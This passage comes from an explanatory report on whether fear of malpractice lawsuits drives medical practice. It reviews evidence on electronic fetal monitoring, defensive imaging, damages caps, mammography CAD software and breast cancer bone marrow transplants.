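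| Outcome | Per 1,000, listening | Per 1,000, monitoring | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death around birth | 3 | 3 | 0.86 (0.59–1.23) |
| Seizures in the newborn | 3 | about 1.5 | 0.50 (0.31–0.80) |
| Cerebral palsy | 3 | 4 | 1.75 (0.84–3.63) |
| Caesarean | 36 | 59 | 1.63 (1.29–2.07) |
| Forceps or vacuum delivery | 102 | 118 | 1.15 (1.01–1.33) |

On these figures, staff would have to monitor 667 women to prevent one seizure, and those women would have about 15 more caesareans between them. If 15 percent of the women would have had a caesarean anyway, which is closer to modern practice, the number of extra operations rises to 61.

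The evidence is weaker than its volume suggests. Alfirevic and colleagues rate only two of the trials as high quality and grade the evidence on deaths, cerebral palsy and caesareans as low quality. Only the Dublin and Seattle trials measured cerebral palsy. Alfirevic and colleagues also calculate that a trial would need more than 50,000 women to detect one death prevented per 1,000 births, so the pooled data cannot exclude a small benefit. A separate 1995 analysis reported fewer deaths from oxygen shortage with monitoring, but one fewer death in the listening group would have made the result statistically insignificant.

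Ordinary hospitals also differ from trials. Intermittent auscultation needs one nurse for each woman, and Graham and colleagues cite a study in which staff completed the recommended schedule in only 3 percent of cases. A hospital without enough nurses may be choosing between electronic monitoring and inadequate auscultation, and no trial has compared the two.

National statistics are consistent with the trials, though they are cruder evidence. According to Graham and colleagues, the American caesarean rate rose from 5 percent before monitoring was introduced to almost 25 percent in the decades after, while the rate of cerebral palsy in full-term babies stayed at one or two per 1,000.

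### Lawsuits over cerebral palsy

A child with severe cerebral palsy needs expensive care for life, which makes birth injury one of the costliest areas of malpractice law. Birth injuries accounted for nearly 60 percent of all malpractice payments in California in 1986, according to the Institute of Medicine committee report *The Effects of Medical Professional Liability on the Practice of Obstetrics*. *Misinformation and Junk Science in Obstetrics Medical Malpractice* (Ross, 2026) reports that 59.6 percent of American obstetrician-gynaecologists have been sued at some point in their careers, and that annual insurance premiums exceed $200,000 in several states.

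Doctors had some reason to fear going without the monitor. In 1981 a federal jury in Oklahoma City ordered an obstetrician to pay $2 million, then the largest malpractice verdict in the state, over a three-year-old with brain damage. During labour the amniotic fluid had contained meconium, the baby's first stool, which can be a sign of distress, and the obstetrician had continued to listen to the heartbeat at intervals. The family's lawyer argued that the meconium made the labour high-risk and that a monitor was needed. He later suggested that the verdict might persuade hospitals to use monitors more. About half of American births already involved a monitor by then, so a verdict like this could help explain the later rise in use but not the original purchases.

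Using the monitor created a different risk, because its tracings could become evidence against the hospital. John Edwards, a trial lawyer who later ran for president, sued a hospital over a girl born in 1979 who developed cerebral palsy. Her obstetrician had already settled for $1.5 million. Edwards centred his case on the tracing, telling the jury that the baby had been asking for help through it for hours before the birth. The jury awarded $6.5 million. Because experts read tracings so differently, each side in such a trial can usually find one who supports its version.

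The Institute of Medicine committee reported that accusations of "failure to monitor" were commonplace, as were accusations of failing to respond to a tracing. A Harvard insurance foundation reviewed 54 obstetric cases and found that nearly two-thirds of the losses involved alleged problems with monitoring or its documentation. Hospital lawyers routinely advised obstetricians to use the monitor and keep the tracing.

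The most forceful critics argue that the lawsuits and the monitor support each other. *Cerebral palsy litigation after fifty years* (Sartwelle, Johnston and colleagues, 2020) calls the idea that monitoring predicts and prevents cerebral palsy a "hoax" on which the worldwide litigation rests. *Continuous Electronic Fetal Monitoring during Labor* (Sartwelle and Johnston, 2018) describes the monitor as the cornerstone of these lawsuits. *Electronic fetal monitoring, cerebral palsy, and caesarean section* (Nelson, Sartwelle and Rouse, 2016), published in the *BMJ*, argues more soberly that routine monitoring and the litigation connected with it keep caesarean rates high. *Electronic Fetal Monitoring* (Kegel, 2016), a news summary of that article, explains that a doctor who sees a slightly abnormal tracing operates, knowing that a vaginal birth could end in a lawsuit if the child later turns out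 to have cerebral palsy.

Thomas Sartwelle is a defence lawyer in Houston, and lawyers who defend obstetricians would benefit if courts stopped trusting tracings. Nelson, his co-author on the *BMJ* article, led the false-positive study, and the article's third author, Dwight Rouse, is an academic obstetrician. The article's account of the trials matches Cochrane's, so readers can accept it without relying on Sartwelle. The claim that litigation sustains monitoring is less secure because it concerns doctors' motives, which the trials did not examine. People on the other side have interests too. Graham and colleagues describe a pioneer of fetal monitoring who became a well-known expert witness and set up a lucrative consulting business. Schifrin (2020), in *Electronic Fetal Monitoring*, replied to recent critics of the monitor, one of whom was writing about a $50 million award.

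The critics' argument is also a problem for the liability explanation. If tracings help plaintiffs win these lawsuits, a hospital that wanted only to reduce its legal risk might do better without them. Fear of lawsuits explains the monitor's continued use only if doctors think having no tracing is legally riskier than having a bad one.

### Thacker's doubts about the liability explanation

Thacker, who co-wrote the critical 1979 assessment of monitoring, thought malpractice was probably a minor cause of its spread. In a later chapter, Thacker gave more weight to academic leaders' enthusiastic promotion of the monitor in journals and at meetings. Obstetricians could also decide to use one without much agreement from others. The Institute of Medicine committee, whose report was published with Thacker's chapter, wrote that liability concerns had partly driven the monitor's initial acceptance,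 but acknowledged that the data were limited. Thacker's view fits the dates better, because almost all teaching hospitals had adopted monitoring before the trials and the Oklahoma verdict. The committee also concluded that liability concerns had helped keep the monitor in use.

Thacker argued that going without a monitor should not lead to liability, because the patient would have to show that the monitor gives reliable information, that the information helps diagnosis, that an effective treatment exists, and that monitoring is better and safer than the alternatives. Doctors disagreed on all of these points. An expert panel convened by the National Institutes of Health had accepted intermittent auscultation for all pregnancies in 1979, which helped anyone relying on the respectable-minority defence. Thacker also suggested that using the monitor carried more legal risk than going without it,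 since it led to more surgery.

However, Thacker was describing how the law is meant to work, and he conceded that juries find it hard to deny compensation to a family with a disabled child. The defence may also have weakened since. In *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice*, De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues (2025) draw on their earlier review of malpractice cases in which the medical evidence conflicted with common practice. Courts usually sided with common practice, and doctors who had instead followed their professional association's evidence-based advice often lost. About 85 percent of labours are now monitored, so a doctor who listens at intervals can cite fewer colleagues who do the same than in 1989.

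De Vries and colleagues also spent 121 hours observing a labour ward in a large American teaching hospital between 2018 and 2019. Staff named fear of lawsuits as one reason for continuous monitoring, but the researchers saw several others. A nurse could watch several patients from a central screen and fill in the notes afterwards from the stored tracing. Doctors who barely knew the nurses on a shift trusted a tracing more than a nurse's report of what she had heard. Some medical students had never heard of intermittent auscultation, and one obstetrician's training programme had not taught it. Another obstetrician said that a tracing does not protect a doctor in court, because experts can read the same tracing differently.

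### States that capped damages

Interviews cannot show how much each of these reasons matters, since doctors may not know. *Defensive versus evidence-based medical technology* (Roth, 2023) compares states instead. If doctors monitor women to protect themselves, monitoring should be less common in states that cap damages, where the legal risk is lower.

Roth examined low-risk births in the United States from 1995 to 2003, where monitoring has the least medical justification and defensive use should be easiest to see. Roth used multilevel models to estimate how the chance that a birth was reported as monitored varied with the state's malpractice laws and lawsuits. These models account for the fact that births in the same state share the same laws and so are not independent. Monitoring was more likely in states that capped damages, the opposite of what would be expected if clinicians were monitoring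 defensively. Roth concludes that actual liability risk does not promote routine monitoring and may deter it.

The result fits Galasso and Luo's rule, since a cap lowers the cost of a dispute. If doctors monitor more when disputes cost less, the monitor must be the legally riskier option, as Thacker suspected and the Edwards case illustrates. Another possible reason, according to Roth, is that states without caps may put more emphasis on patients' rights and the quality of care.

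This comparison of states is not randomized. States that cap damages may differ from the others in hospital size, nurse staffing or medical culture, any of which could affect monitoring. Hospitals in some states may also record monitoring more carefully. The study begins two decades after teaching hospitals adopted the monitor, so it cannot explain the purchases of the 1970s.

The finding counts against the simplest version of lock-in, in which doctors respond accurately to the legal risk in their state and would give up the monitor if that risk fell. It counts less against a version based on custom and belief. A cap limits the size of an award but does not change the standard of care, so a doctor who abandons a customary device can still lose a lawsuit, and any lawsuit takes time and hurts the doctor's reputation. Doctors may also fear lawsuits equally in every state, whatever the law, but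 such a fear is hard to distinguish from habit, and Roth's data cannot separate the two.

The hospital that De Vries and colleagues observed offers a small piece of evidence for the role of habit. Its electronic records system used to order continuous monitoring automatically for every woman admitted in labour. A committee of midwives, doctors and nurses changed the default to intermittent auscultation, and anyone ordering continuous monitoring then had to enter a risk factor. Auscultation became more common among the women suited to it, although malpractice law had not changed. Such a change may be easier for doctors at a teaching hospital than for those in private practice because, as one obstetrician there pointed out, they can rely on the hospital's legal staff and resources.

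## Defensive imaging

Roth's comparison of states concerned one machine in one specialty. Imaging offers a wider test of whether fear of lawsuits changes medical practice, because doctors in almost every field order scans and insurers keep records of them. Defensive imaging means ordering an x-ray, a CT scan (a cross-sectional picture built from many x-rays) or an MRI scan (a picture made with magnets and radio waves) mainly from fear of a lawsuit rather than because the doctor expects it to help the patient. It can harm patients, because CT scans expose them to radiation and any scan can show a harmless abnormality that leads to more tests.

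Researchers class extra scans ordered out of fear of liability as "assurance behavior". Relias Media's *Defensive medicine comes at a high cost to doctors* explains that doctors add services of little or no medical value to prevent bad outcomes, discourage claims or persuade a court that they met the standard of care. The same fear can lead to "avoidance behavior", in which doctors turn away risky patients or give up risky procedures. A law that reassures doctors could therefore increase imaging in one respect, since doctors who accept sicker patients will probably order more scans.

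### What doctors report

In May 2003 David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in the six specialties that paid most for liability insurance, including emergency medicine, neurosurgery and obstetrics. Of the 1,333 doctors they wrote to, 824 replied. Dermatology Times reports that 93 percent of these said they practised defensive medicine. Three-quarters said they did so often, according to AuntMinnie's *JAMA study defensive medicine fuels unneeded imaging exams* (2005). When the doctors described their latest defensive act, unneeded imaging was by far the most common answer, at 43 percent.

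Studdert chose Pennsylvania because it was an extreme case. *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon* reports that several liability insurers had recently left the state and the rest had raised their premiums sharply.

A survey like this counts doctors rather than scans, so the 93 percent includes both surgeons who order one needless scan a month and surgeons who order ten a day. Doctors whose premiums were rising sharply also had a political reason to blame lawsuits, since many wanted legislators to limit lawsuits. Few doctors can say reliably what they would have done if nobody could sue, because the same scan may also settle a doubtful diagnosis, reassure the patient and bring in a fee.

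Doctors elsewhere give similar answers. In *Defensive Medicine in Israel*, 60 percent of specialists said they routinely practised defensively. The article compares this with 46 percent in Australia and 75 percent in England, where the surveys covered only general practitioners. The questions and the kinds of doctor surveyed differed, so the gaps between countries are poor evidence of differences in legal risk.

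A later and more useful figure comes from Pennsylvania's orthopaedic surgeons, who classed almost 20 percent of their own imaging orders as defensive (Pho, 2011, *Defensive medicine accounts for 20 percent of MRI scans and x-rays*). The study was prospective, so the surgeons did not have to recall their motives later. Taken literally, the figure implies that abolishing lawsuits would cut these surgeons' imaging by about a fifth.

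*Fear of lawsuits linked to MDs' decisions* reports that, in the study I.M. Matters describes, doctors' fear of lawsuits predicted testing better than the malpractice risk in their state did. Tort reform, meaning laws that make lawsuits harder to bring or cheaper to lose, made little difference.

### States with costlier lawsuits

Economists can avoid the problem of self-report by comparing what doctors do in places with different lawsuit costs. Katherine Baicker, Elliott Fisher and Amitabh Chandra did this in *Malpractice Liability Costs and the Practice of Medicine in the Medicare Program* (2007), using spending by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. A 10 percent rise in malpractice payments per doctor was associated with a 1 percent rise in Medicare's payments for doctors' services and a 2.2 percent rise in the imaging portion of those payments.

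A later study found nearly the same ratio. According to Applied Radiology's *Physicians Practicing in Areas with High Malpractice Claims Order More Advanced Imaging*, each 1 percent increase in paid claims preceded a 0.20 percent increase in Medicare patients' use of advanced imaging, which included ultrasound and nuclear scans as well as CT and MRI.

These are associations, and other differences between states could produce them. Where patients and doctors both expect aggressive treatment, there may be more scans and more lawsuits. Imaging can also lead to claims, since a radiologist can misread any extra scan. The earlier *The Effect of Malpractice Liability on the Delivery of Health Care* (Baicker and Chandra, 2005) found little evidence that higher malpractice costs increased the use of most treatments, though screening tests such as mammography may have increased.

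### Emergency doctors with near immunity

A change in the law is better evidence, because researchers can compare the same hospitals before and after it. In Texas from 2003, and in Georgia and South Carolina from 2005, patients could no longer win emergency-care cases by proving ordinary negligence. According to Physician's Weekly, Georgia and South Carolina required gross negligence and Texas required "willful and wanton negligence", which is much the same. Roughly, the patient had to show that the doctor knew the conduct was likely to cause serious injury. The Hospitalist reports that lawyers in the three states called this "virtual immunity".

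*The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared each reform state with neighbouring states that kept the old rule. If imaging changed as much in Texas as in its neighbours, the reform had no effect. The study used 3.8 million Medicare records from 1,166 emergency departments between 1997 and 2011, according to Insurance Journal's *Tougher State Malpractice Laws May Not Reduce Defensive Medicine* (2014). For each reform state, it measured the use of CT or MRI, hospital admissions and charges per visit, for a total of nine tests.

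There was no effect on imaging or admissions in any of the three states. Charges fell by 3.6 percent in Georgia, but there was no effect on charges in the other two states.

Texas doctors' legal risk did fall. Guts and Growth's *Malpractice Reform, Defensive Medicine, and Real World Costs* notes that malpractice claims there fell by 60 percent and payments by 70 percent after reforms that also covered other specialties. If the association of 0.20 percent more imaging with each 1 percent more claims were causal, that fall in claims should have cut advanced imaging by about 12 percent.

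Most of the study's Medicare patients were past working age and had little future income to claim in damages, so doctors may have feared their lawsuits less even before the new rule. The billing records also couldn't show whether emergency doctors knew about the rule or trusted it. Waxman's team concluded more bluntly that doctors "are less motivated by legal risk than they believe themselves to be," as quoted in Day on Torts' *NEJM Study on Defensive Medicine*.

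### Patients who cannot sue

US federal law bars active-duty service members from suing over their care at military hospitals. Their families can sue over care at the same hospitals, and both groups can sue over care at civilian ones. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this difference to study the closure of some base hospitals, which sent patients to civilian hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health. The move gave service members the right to sue, which their families already had. If liability leads doctors to treat patients more, the move should have increased treatment more for service members than for their families.

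Frakes and Gruber found "suggestive evidence" that immunity lowers spending on hospital inpatients by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they attribute much of the difference to fewer diagnostic tests. Most of the tests listed in their online appendix were scans or endoscopies, which use a camera to look inside the body. So imaging probably accounts for part of the effect, although the 5 percent refers to all inpatient spending.

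This is the best evidence that defensive medicine exists, and it suggests the amount is modest. Few other places allow such a comparison because similar patients usually have the same right to sue, as NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* points out. But service members are younger and fitter than most hospital patients, and military doctors earn salaries rather than a fee for each scan, so the result may not carry over to an 80-year-old in a private hospital.

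### Damages caps

Most American research concerns damages caps. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan reported in 1996 that caps and similar reforms cut hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5 to 9 percent without a substantial effect on deaths. Advocates of tort reform have often relied on that finding.

In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman retested Kessler and McClellan's finding. Using much the same control variables, they found a similar drop in Medicare spending after the caps of the 1980s, but the drop shrank to nearly zero when they controlled for more differences between states. After states adopted caps in the 2000s, Medicare's spending on hospital stays did not fall, and its spending on doctors' services and outpatient tests rose by about 4 percent. Medicare sets its own prices, so the rise probably reflects more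 services or costlier ones.

Total spending can hide changes in imaging, which Ali Moghtaderi and colleagues measured directly in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine*. Using individual patient records, they found that rates of the main imaging tests rose after the damage caps of the 2000s, while heart procedures such as stents and bypass operations fell. They suggest that doctors who worry less about lawsuits tolerate more uncertainty about how to treat a patient, which could make care either cheaper or more expensive.

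*The Impact of State Tort Reforms on Imaging Utilization* found the opposite for plain x-rays. In a national survey of visits to doctors' offices from 1999 to 2010, primary care doctors ordered about 1 percent fewer x-rays after permanent caps. Medical Xpress' *Study finds state tort reforms linked to decreases in radiography utilization* (2016) reports that orders rose again when a state reversed its reform. This reversal is fairly good evidence that the law caused the drop, but the drop is small, and an x-ray is the cheapest kind of imaging.

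The newest work has not settled the matter. *Malpractice factors tied to imaging use in emergency department* (Allegretto) describes a study of 630,227 emergency visits for headache by patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Doctors ordered imaging at 39.1 percent of the visits. The odds of imaging were 21 percent lower in states with caps, which would reduce a 39 percent rate to roughly 34 percent. However, imaging was also slightly less likely where the average malpractice payment was larger, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of lawsuits led doctors to order more imaging. All the visits took place in 2019, so the study could not show how imaging changed after a state changed its law.

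In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) review more than 100 pieces of evidence and conclude that caps on awards for pain and suffering have made no clear difference to diagnostic testing, though they have generally reduced other kinds of care. The evidence includes a recent study that found no effect on testing or imaging from the caps North Carolina and Tennessee adopted in 2011. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, but hospitals tend to favour caps, so the finding on testing is unlikely to reflect the funder's interest.

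Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a study may find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one. They add that most of this research predates newer statistical methods for studying laws that take effect in different states at different times.

### In the weeks after a lawsuit

*Fear and Defensive Medicine* (Fang, Li and Xiang, 2025) links insurance claims to malpractice cases in a Chinese city. After a lawsuit, doctors turned away high-risk patients, operated less and ordered more diagnostic tests, but their patients did no better. Departments not named in the suit reacted too. The effect disappeared within ten weeks.

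Doctors reacted similarly whether the hospital won or lost, and far more strongly when someone violently attacked a colleague. Fang and colleagues conclude that distress, more than money, drives defensive behaviour.

Kim and Li (2024) tracked the share of MRI scans that find a problem, which avoids having to ask doctors about their motives. If 50 of a hospital's 100 scans find a problem and doctors add 20 scans of patients who turn out to have nothing wrong, the share falls from 50 to about 42 percent. Kim and Li found that the share fell after litigation against Chinese hospitals because the number of negative scans rose. Unlike Fang and colleagues, they found a stronger reaction in hospitals that had lost their cases, so money or blame may matter after all. A falling share shows that the extra scans were less likely to find a problem, but a negative scan can still be useful if it rules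 out something dangerous.

*Emergency Physician Practice Changes After Being Named in a Malpractice Claim* (2020), an American study, compared emergency doctors named in a claim with matched colleagues in the same departments. After the claims, the two groups did not differ in how intensively or how quickly they treated patients, though patients gave the sued doctors better ratings. The study's broad measures could miss a few extra scans.

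### Doctors who spent more were sued less

Whether extra testing prevents lawsuits is a separate question. *Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims* (Jena, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2015) linked nearly all admissions to Florida's acute care hospitals from 2000 to 2009 to the doctors' malpractice histories. The data covered nearly 19 million admissions, 24,637 doctors in seven specialties and 4,342 claims, a rate of 2.8 percent per doctor per year, according to HealthDay's *Doctors who order more tests have fewer malpractice claims* (2015). The researchers ranked doctors within each specialty by their patients' average hospital charges and counted claims about the following year's care, after adjusting for patients' characteristics and diagnoses.

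Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine 'Work'?* reports that doctors with higher charges faced significantly fewer malpractice claims in six of the seven specialties studied. Among internists, the fifth with the lowest charges averaged $19,725 per admission and had a 1.5 percent chance of a claim. The fifth with the highest charges averaged $39,379 and had a 0.3 percent chance. Obstetricians who performed more caesareans also faced fewer claims.

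These figures make extra testing look prudent to a doctor. Suppose the link is causal and an internist admits 100 patients a year. Moving from the lowest group to the highest would avoid one claim in about 83 years of practice and add about $160 million in hospital charges. Insurers pay less than hospitals charge, but the bill would still be very large, and the doctor would bear almost none of it.

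The study does not establish that the extra spending helped patients, because it counted malpractice claims, not patients' recoveries. Doctors who spend more might make fewer mistakes, which would justify the spending. They might make as many mistakes but seem more thorough, so that patients forgive them, or their fuller records might discourage lawyers. Either of these would only protect the doctor. HealthExec's *Greater resource use among physicians is associated with fewer malpractice claims* reports that Jena's team acknowledged that the implications depend on which mechanism applies.

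The link between higher physician spending and fewer malpractice claims may not be causal. The study lacked data on how ill each patient was, and gravely ill patients may cost more to treat and be less surprised by a bad outcome, and so less likely to sue. *Physician spending and risk of malpractice claims* (2015), a letter to the *BMJ*, suggested patients' socioeconomic status as another possible factor. *Does defensive medicine protect doctors against malpractice claims?* (Bishop and Pesko, 2015), an editorial published with the study, concluded that it was too early to tell.

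Even if extra care reduces claims, the figures cover everything a hospital bills for, so they cannot show that scans in particular protect the doctor.

### Why the estimates differ

The surveys and the causal studies conflict less than they appear to, because their figures measure different things. The Pennsylvania survey's 93 percent is a share of doctors, the orthopaedic surgeons' 20 percent is a share of their scans, and the military study's 5 percent is a share of all inpatient spending. A doctor who orders one scan in fifty out of fear of liability can truthfully say in a survey that this fear affects her practice.

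Still, if a fifth of scans existed only because of lawsuits, imaging should have fallen sharply in Texas, and it did not. The evidence fits a small effect, perhaps a few percent of care when liability disappears completely, and a change in imaging that is too small or too variable to measure reliably when a state only caps awards. The effect is easier to detect where an extra test is cheap and carries little risk for the doctor. *Increased Perception of Malpractice Liability and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* studied court rulings in Taiwan that made obstetricians feel more exposed to lawsuits. The obstetricians most at risk ordered more laboratory tests but did not perform more caesareans.

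Payment incentives may explain why a weaker threat of lawsuits changes so little. Frakes argues in a law review article that financial incentives to overtreat can crowd out the effect of liability. If a doctor would order a scan because the hospital earns a fee for it, the doctor will still order it without the fear of a lawsuit. This would also help explain why an effect appeared among salaried military doctors. Frakes predicts that defensive medicine will become easier to see if payment reforms curb the incentive to overtreat.

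He also expects more from reforms that restructure liability than from those that only limit awards. The emergency-care reforms fit that view poorly, since they replaced the ordinary standard with a far more lenient one and imaging did not fall. But they gave doctors no guidance about which scans to leave out. Imaging decision rules provide such guidance, and Medicare's appropriate-use programme was meant to, but the agency rescinded its regulations from January 2024.

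Doctors' fears may also not follow the law closely. If the Chinese findings apply elsewhere, doctors fear the accusation itself, which a cap on damages does not prevent. Roth's finding that fetal monitoring was more common in states with caps is consistent with this. Emergency doctors also know little about most of their patients and have a scanner close by, so a quick CT is often the easiest way to decide whether someone can go home. A doctor trained to work this way may call the habit defensive and keep it after the legal threat has gone.

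### Ordering a scan and buying a machine

Almost all of these studies measure how often doctors used equipment that hospitals already owned. A doctor can order an extra CT in seconds and cut back the next month. Buying a new device commits a hospital's money for years and usually requires managers, doctors and finance staff to agree. Fear that fades in ten weeks can produce a burst of extra scans, but it is less likely to sustain a purchase through a budget cycle. If the purchase does go through, the hospital still has the device after the fear has passed.

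Defensive scans and device purchases are also paid for differently. When a doctor orders a defensive scan, the patient's insurer usually pays and the hospital may earn a fee. When a hospital buys a device, it pays first and recovers the money only if insurers reimburse the device's use or the device saves staff time or legal costs. Small effects of liability on scan orders therefore do not establish whether its effect on purchases is small or large.

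The medical uncertainty also differs. Doctors know what a CT scan can detect but may not know whether a particular patient needs one. With an unproven device, nobody knows whether it helps any group of patients, so buying it for fear of being sued exposes all of them to that uncertainty. However, a patient has a weaker legal claim over a missing device than over a missed scan, because custom protects a hospital that lacks a new device but not a doctor who fails to use a scanner that colleagues use every day.

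Few researchers have directly tested whether liability affects adoption. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a 2008 article by Alfredo Esposto on the spread of diagnostic technologies, which linked tort reform to lower use of diagnostic services. They class it as associational, meaning it compares states that may differ in other ways. Galasso and Luo's study of patents is stronger evidence that liability raises demand for new devices.

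## Four other technologies that spread before proof

Few studies directly test whether liability affects adoption, so the next best evidence is the history of particular technologies. A history cannot show what would have happened without the threat of lawsuits, but its dates can rule out some explanations. A verdict or an insurance fee, for example, cannot explain purchases made before it existed. American doctors adopted mammogram-reading software, a cancer treatment, a blood test and an anaesthetic monitor before any randomised trial had shown that patients did better. The roles of lawsuits and luck differed in each case.

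### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which predates deep learning, marks suspicious areas on medical images. In breast screening, the radiologist reads the mammogram, then looks again wherever the software has left a mark. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, after promising studies in which radiologists read test sets of mammograms. In 2004, *New technologies in screening for breast cancer*, a systematic review, found only four studies of CAD in actual screening that met its criteria.

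Three years after approval, about 10 percent of American mammography centres had CAD. Medicare began paying extra for it in 2001, under a law Congress passed the year before, and many private insurers paid too. By around 2010, radiologists were using it on almost three-quarters of American screening mammograms, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

The best-known early test of CAD in ordinary practice appeared in 2007. Fenton and colleagues studied 43 centres in three states, seven of which installed the software between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, radiologists called back 101 of every 1,000 women for further tests before CAD and 132 after. Biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 women, while cancers found rose only from 4.15 to 4.20. Fenton told Health Imaging, in *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*, that it was unfortunate the software had spread so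 widely before anyone was certain of its benefits.

The study had too few cancers to exclude a modest benefit. Only 156 women screened with CAD had breast cancer, and the rise in the share of cancers that radiologists caught, from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, could have been chance. The centres had also used the software for only 18 months on average, so their radiologists may still have been learning which marks to ignore. A larger follow-up, summarised in NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD. The callback rate rose only from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, so the software did less harm than the first study suggested, but the share of cancers caught did not improve.

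Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, repeated the comparison using about 496,000 digital mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. They caught 85.3 percent of cancers with the software and 87.3 percent without it. Lehman's team estimated that CAD cost the United States more than $400 million a year.

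CAD does better when it replaces a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using CAD with two readers in a trial of 31,057 women in England, where two people normally read each mammogram. The single reader with CAD caught 198 of 227 cancers and the pair caught 199, though the single reader called back slightly more women. This is a fair argument for CAD where a second reader is expensive or hard to find, but most American centres already had only one reader and added CAD without replacing anyone.

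A radiologist might want CAD for legal reasons. Missed breast cancers often lead to lawsuits, and a radiologist who used the software can tell a jury that a computer checked the image too. But the software also marks many normal mammograms, so radiologists routinely dismiss its marks. If a cancer later appears where a radiologist dismissed a mark, the patient's lawyer can use a stored copy of the mark as evidence. Radiologists worried about this, and some questioned whether to keep the marks after reading the image.

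Payment explains the spread better than liability does. Radiologists faced lawsuits over missed cancers throughout the period, yet only a tenth of centres had bought the software when Medicare's fee began, and most of the growth came afterwards. The fee was small, roughly $15 per mammogram at the start, but a centre reading 10,000 mammograms a year would have collected about $150,000 if every insurer had matched it. But centres were also replacing film with digital mammography, which made the software easier to run.

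In 2017 the billing codes for mammography combined the fee for computer-aided detection (CAD) with the fee for the mammogram, so a centre earned the same with or without the software. By then most centres owned it. Fear of a lawsuit could plausibly matter more after the change, since a centre that switched CAD off might have to explain the decision to a woman whose cancer it had missed. But leaving installed software running costs little, so its continued use after 2017 would be weak evidence that centres feared lawsuits.

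### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

High doses of chemotherapy kill more cancer cells than ordinary doses, but they also destroy the bone marrow, which makes the blood cells that fight infection. In an autologous transplant, doctors remove some of the patient's own marrow or blood stem cells, give chemotherapy at 2 to 10 times the standard dose, and then return the cells. Doctors already used this method for certain leukaemias and lymphomas, and in the late 1980s they began to use it widely for breast cancer.

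GAO's *Health Insurance* (1996), a report by the audit agency of Congress, estimates that the number of American breast cancer patients having transplants rose from 522 in 1989 to 4,000 in 1994. A transplant cost $80,000 to more than $150,000, compared with $15,000 to $40,000 for conventional chemotherapy. Several studies had found that transplant patients lived longer, but doctors may have chosen healthier patients for the treatment, and the studies could not separate this from the treatment's effect. A new drug with similar evidence would have stayed mostly inside clinical trials until the FDA approved it, but the FDA does not approve procedures, so transplants faced no comparable limit.

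Insurers were the main obstacle, and patients sued them over coverage, not malpractice. Insurance contracts usually excluded "experimental" treatment without clearly defining the word. Courts considered, among other things, whether doctors generally accepted the transplant as a treatment for breast cancer, so something like custom mattered in these cases too. Each insurer that paid made it harder for the next one to call the treatment experimental.

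Nelene Fox, a Californian with breast cancer, asked her insurer, Health Net, to pay for a transplant. Health Net refused. She raised $212,000 in donations, had the treatment, and died eight months later at 40. In December 1993 a jury awarded her family $89 million, including $77 million in punitive damages. The family's lawyer had argued that Health Net denied coverage to save money and that the delay reduced her chance of survival, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net Settles Lawsuit Over Denial of Cancer Treatment* (1994).

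The jury did not need to believe the treatment worked in order to be angry with Health Net. Hoff, in *BMT*, a legal column for cancer centres, notes that the company's policy specifically listed marrow transplants as a covered service, and that an internal study had found that three out of four health maintenance organisations provided the treatment. Health Net's president continued to say that the treatment would probably have done Fox more harm than good.

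The two sides settled in 1994 for an undisclosed sum. Analysts thought Health Net had set aside about $5 million, far less than the verdict. Refusing transplants was still a financial risk for other insurers. If a transplant cost $100,000 more than ordinary chemotherapy, refusing would save money only when fewer than one refusal in 890 led to a payment like the Fox verdict, or fewer than one in 50 led to a payment of $5 million, before legal fees and bad publicity. Fox's lawyer said that insurers had since reversed their refusals for about 65 of his other clients.

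GAO interviewed officials at 12 insurers in 1995. Eleven of them regarded the treatment as experimental or not yet standard, but all 12 paid for it, and only one required patients to join a clinical trial. Nine mentioned litigation as a reason, and five counted it among the most important. Six had been sued before they changed their policies. But seven also named the early clinical evidence as a primary reason, so fear of lawsuits was only part of the insurers' own explanation.

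Insurers were already facing lawsuits and often approving coverage before the Fox verdict. *Suing Insurers* (Wieseman, 1991) describes suits against Blue Cross/Blue Shield plans and Prudential. GAO cites a study of 533 breast cancer patients who asked for coverage within clinical trials between 1989 and 1992, 77 percent of whom got it at the first request. Much of the growth in transplants had probably already happened by the time of the verdict, which mainly made it more dangerous for the remaining insurers to refuse.

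Legislators added to the pressure. By June 1995 seven states had laws requiring insurers to cover the treatment or at least offer coverage. ACCC, an association of cancer centres, reported that the Minnesota bill appeared days before a committee deadline and passed quickly amid intense media coverage, despite opposition from insurers and some researchers. In September 1994 the federal government also told the health plans covering its 9 million employees and dependants to pay for it. The government admitted that the evidence was mixed and said its main reason was that so many insurers were already paying.

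The mandates themselves may have changed little. Oncology NEWS International's *Mandated ABMT Coverage May Not Lead to More Procedures* describes a Massachusetts study that found no significant rise in transplants from the state's mandate. The mandate would have had little effect if most insurers there had already given in to pressure to pay. Of the 12 insurers GAO spoke to, three were subject to a state mandate, and only one of those said it would have refused coverage without it.

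Many oncologists believed in the treatment, and GAO reports that it could be highly profitable for hospitals. Patients with advanced breast cancer had few other hopes. Lawsuits probably did not create this demand, but they made it harder for insurers to refuse coverage, and only insurers had both a motive and the power to refuse.

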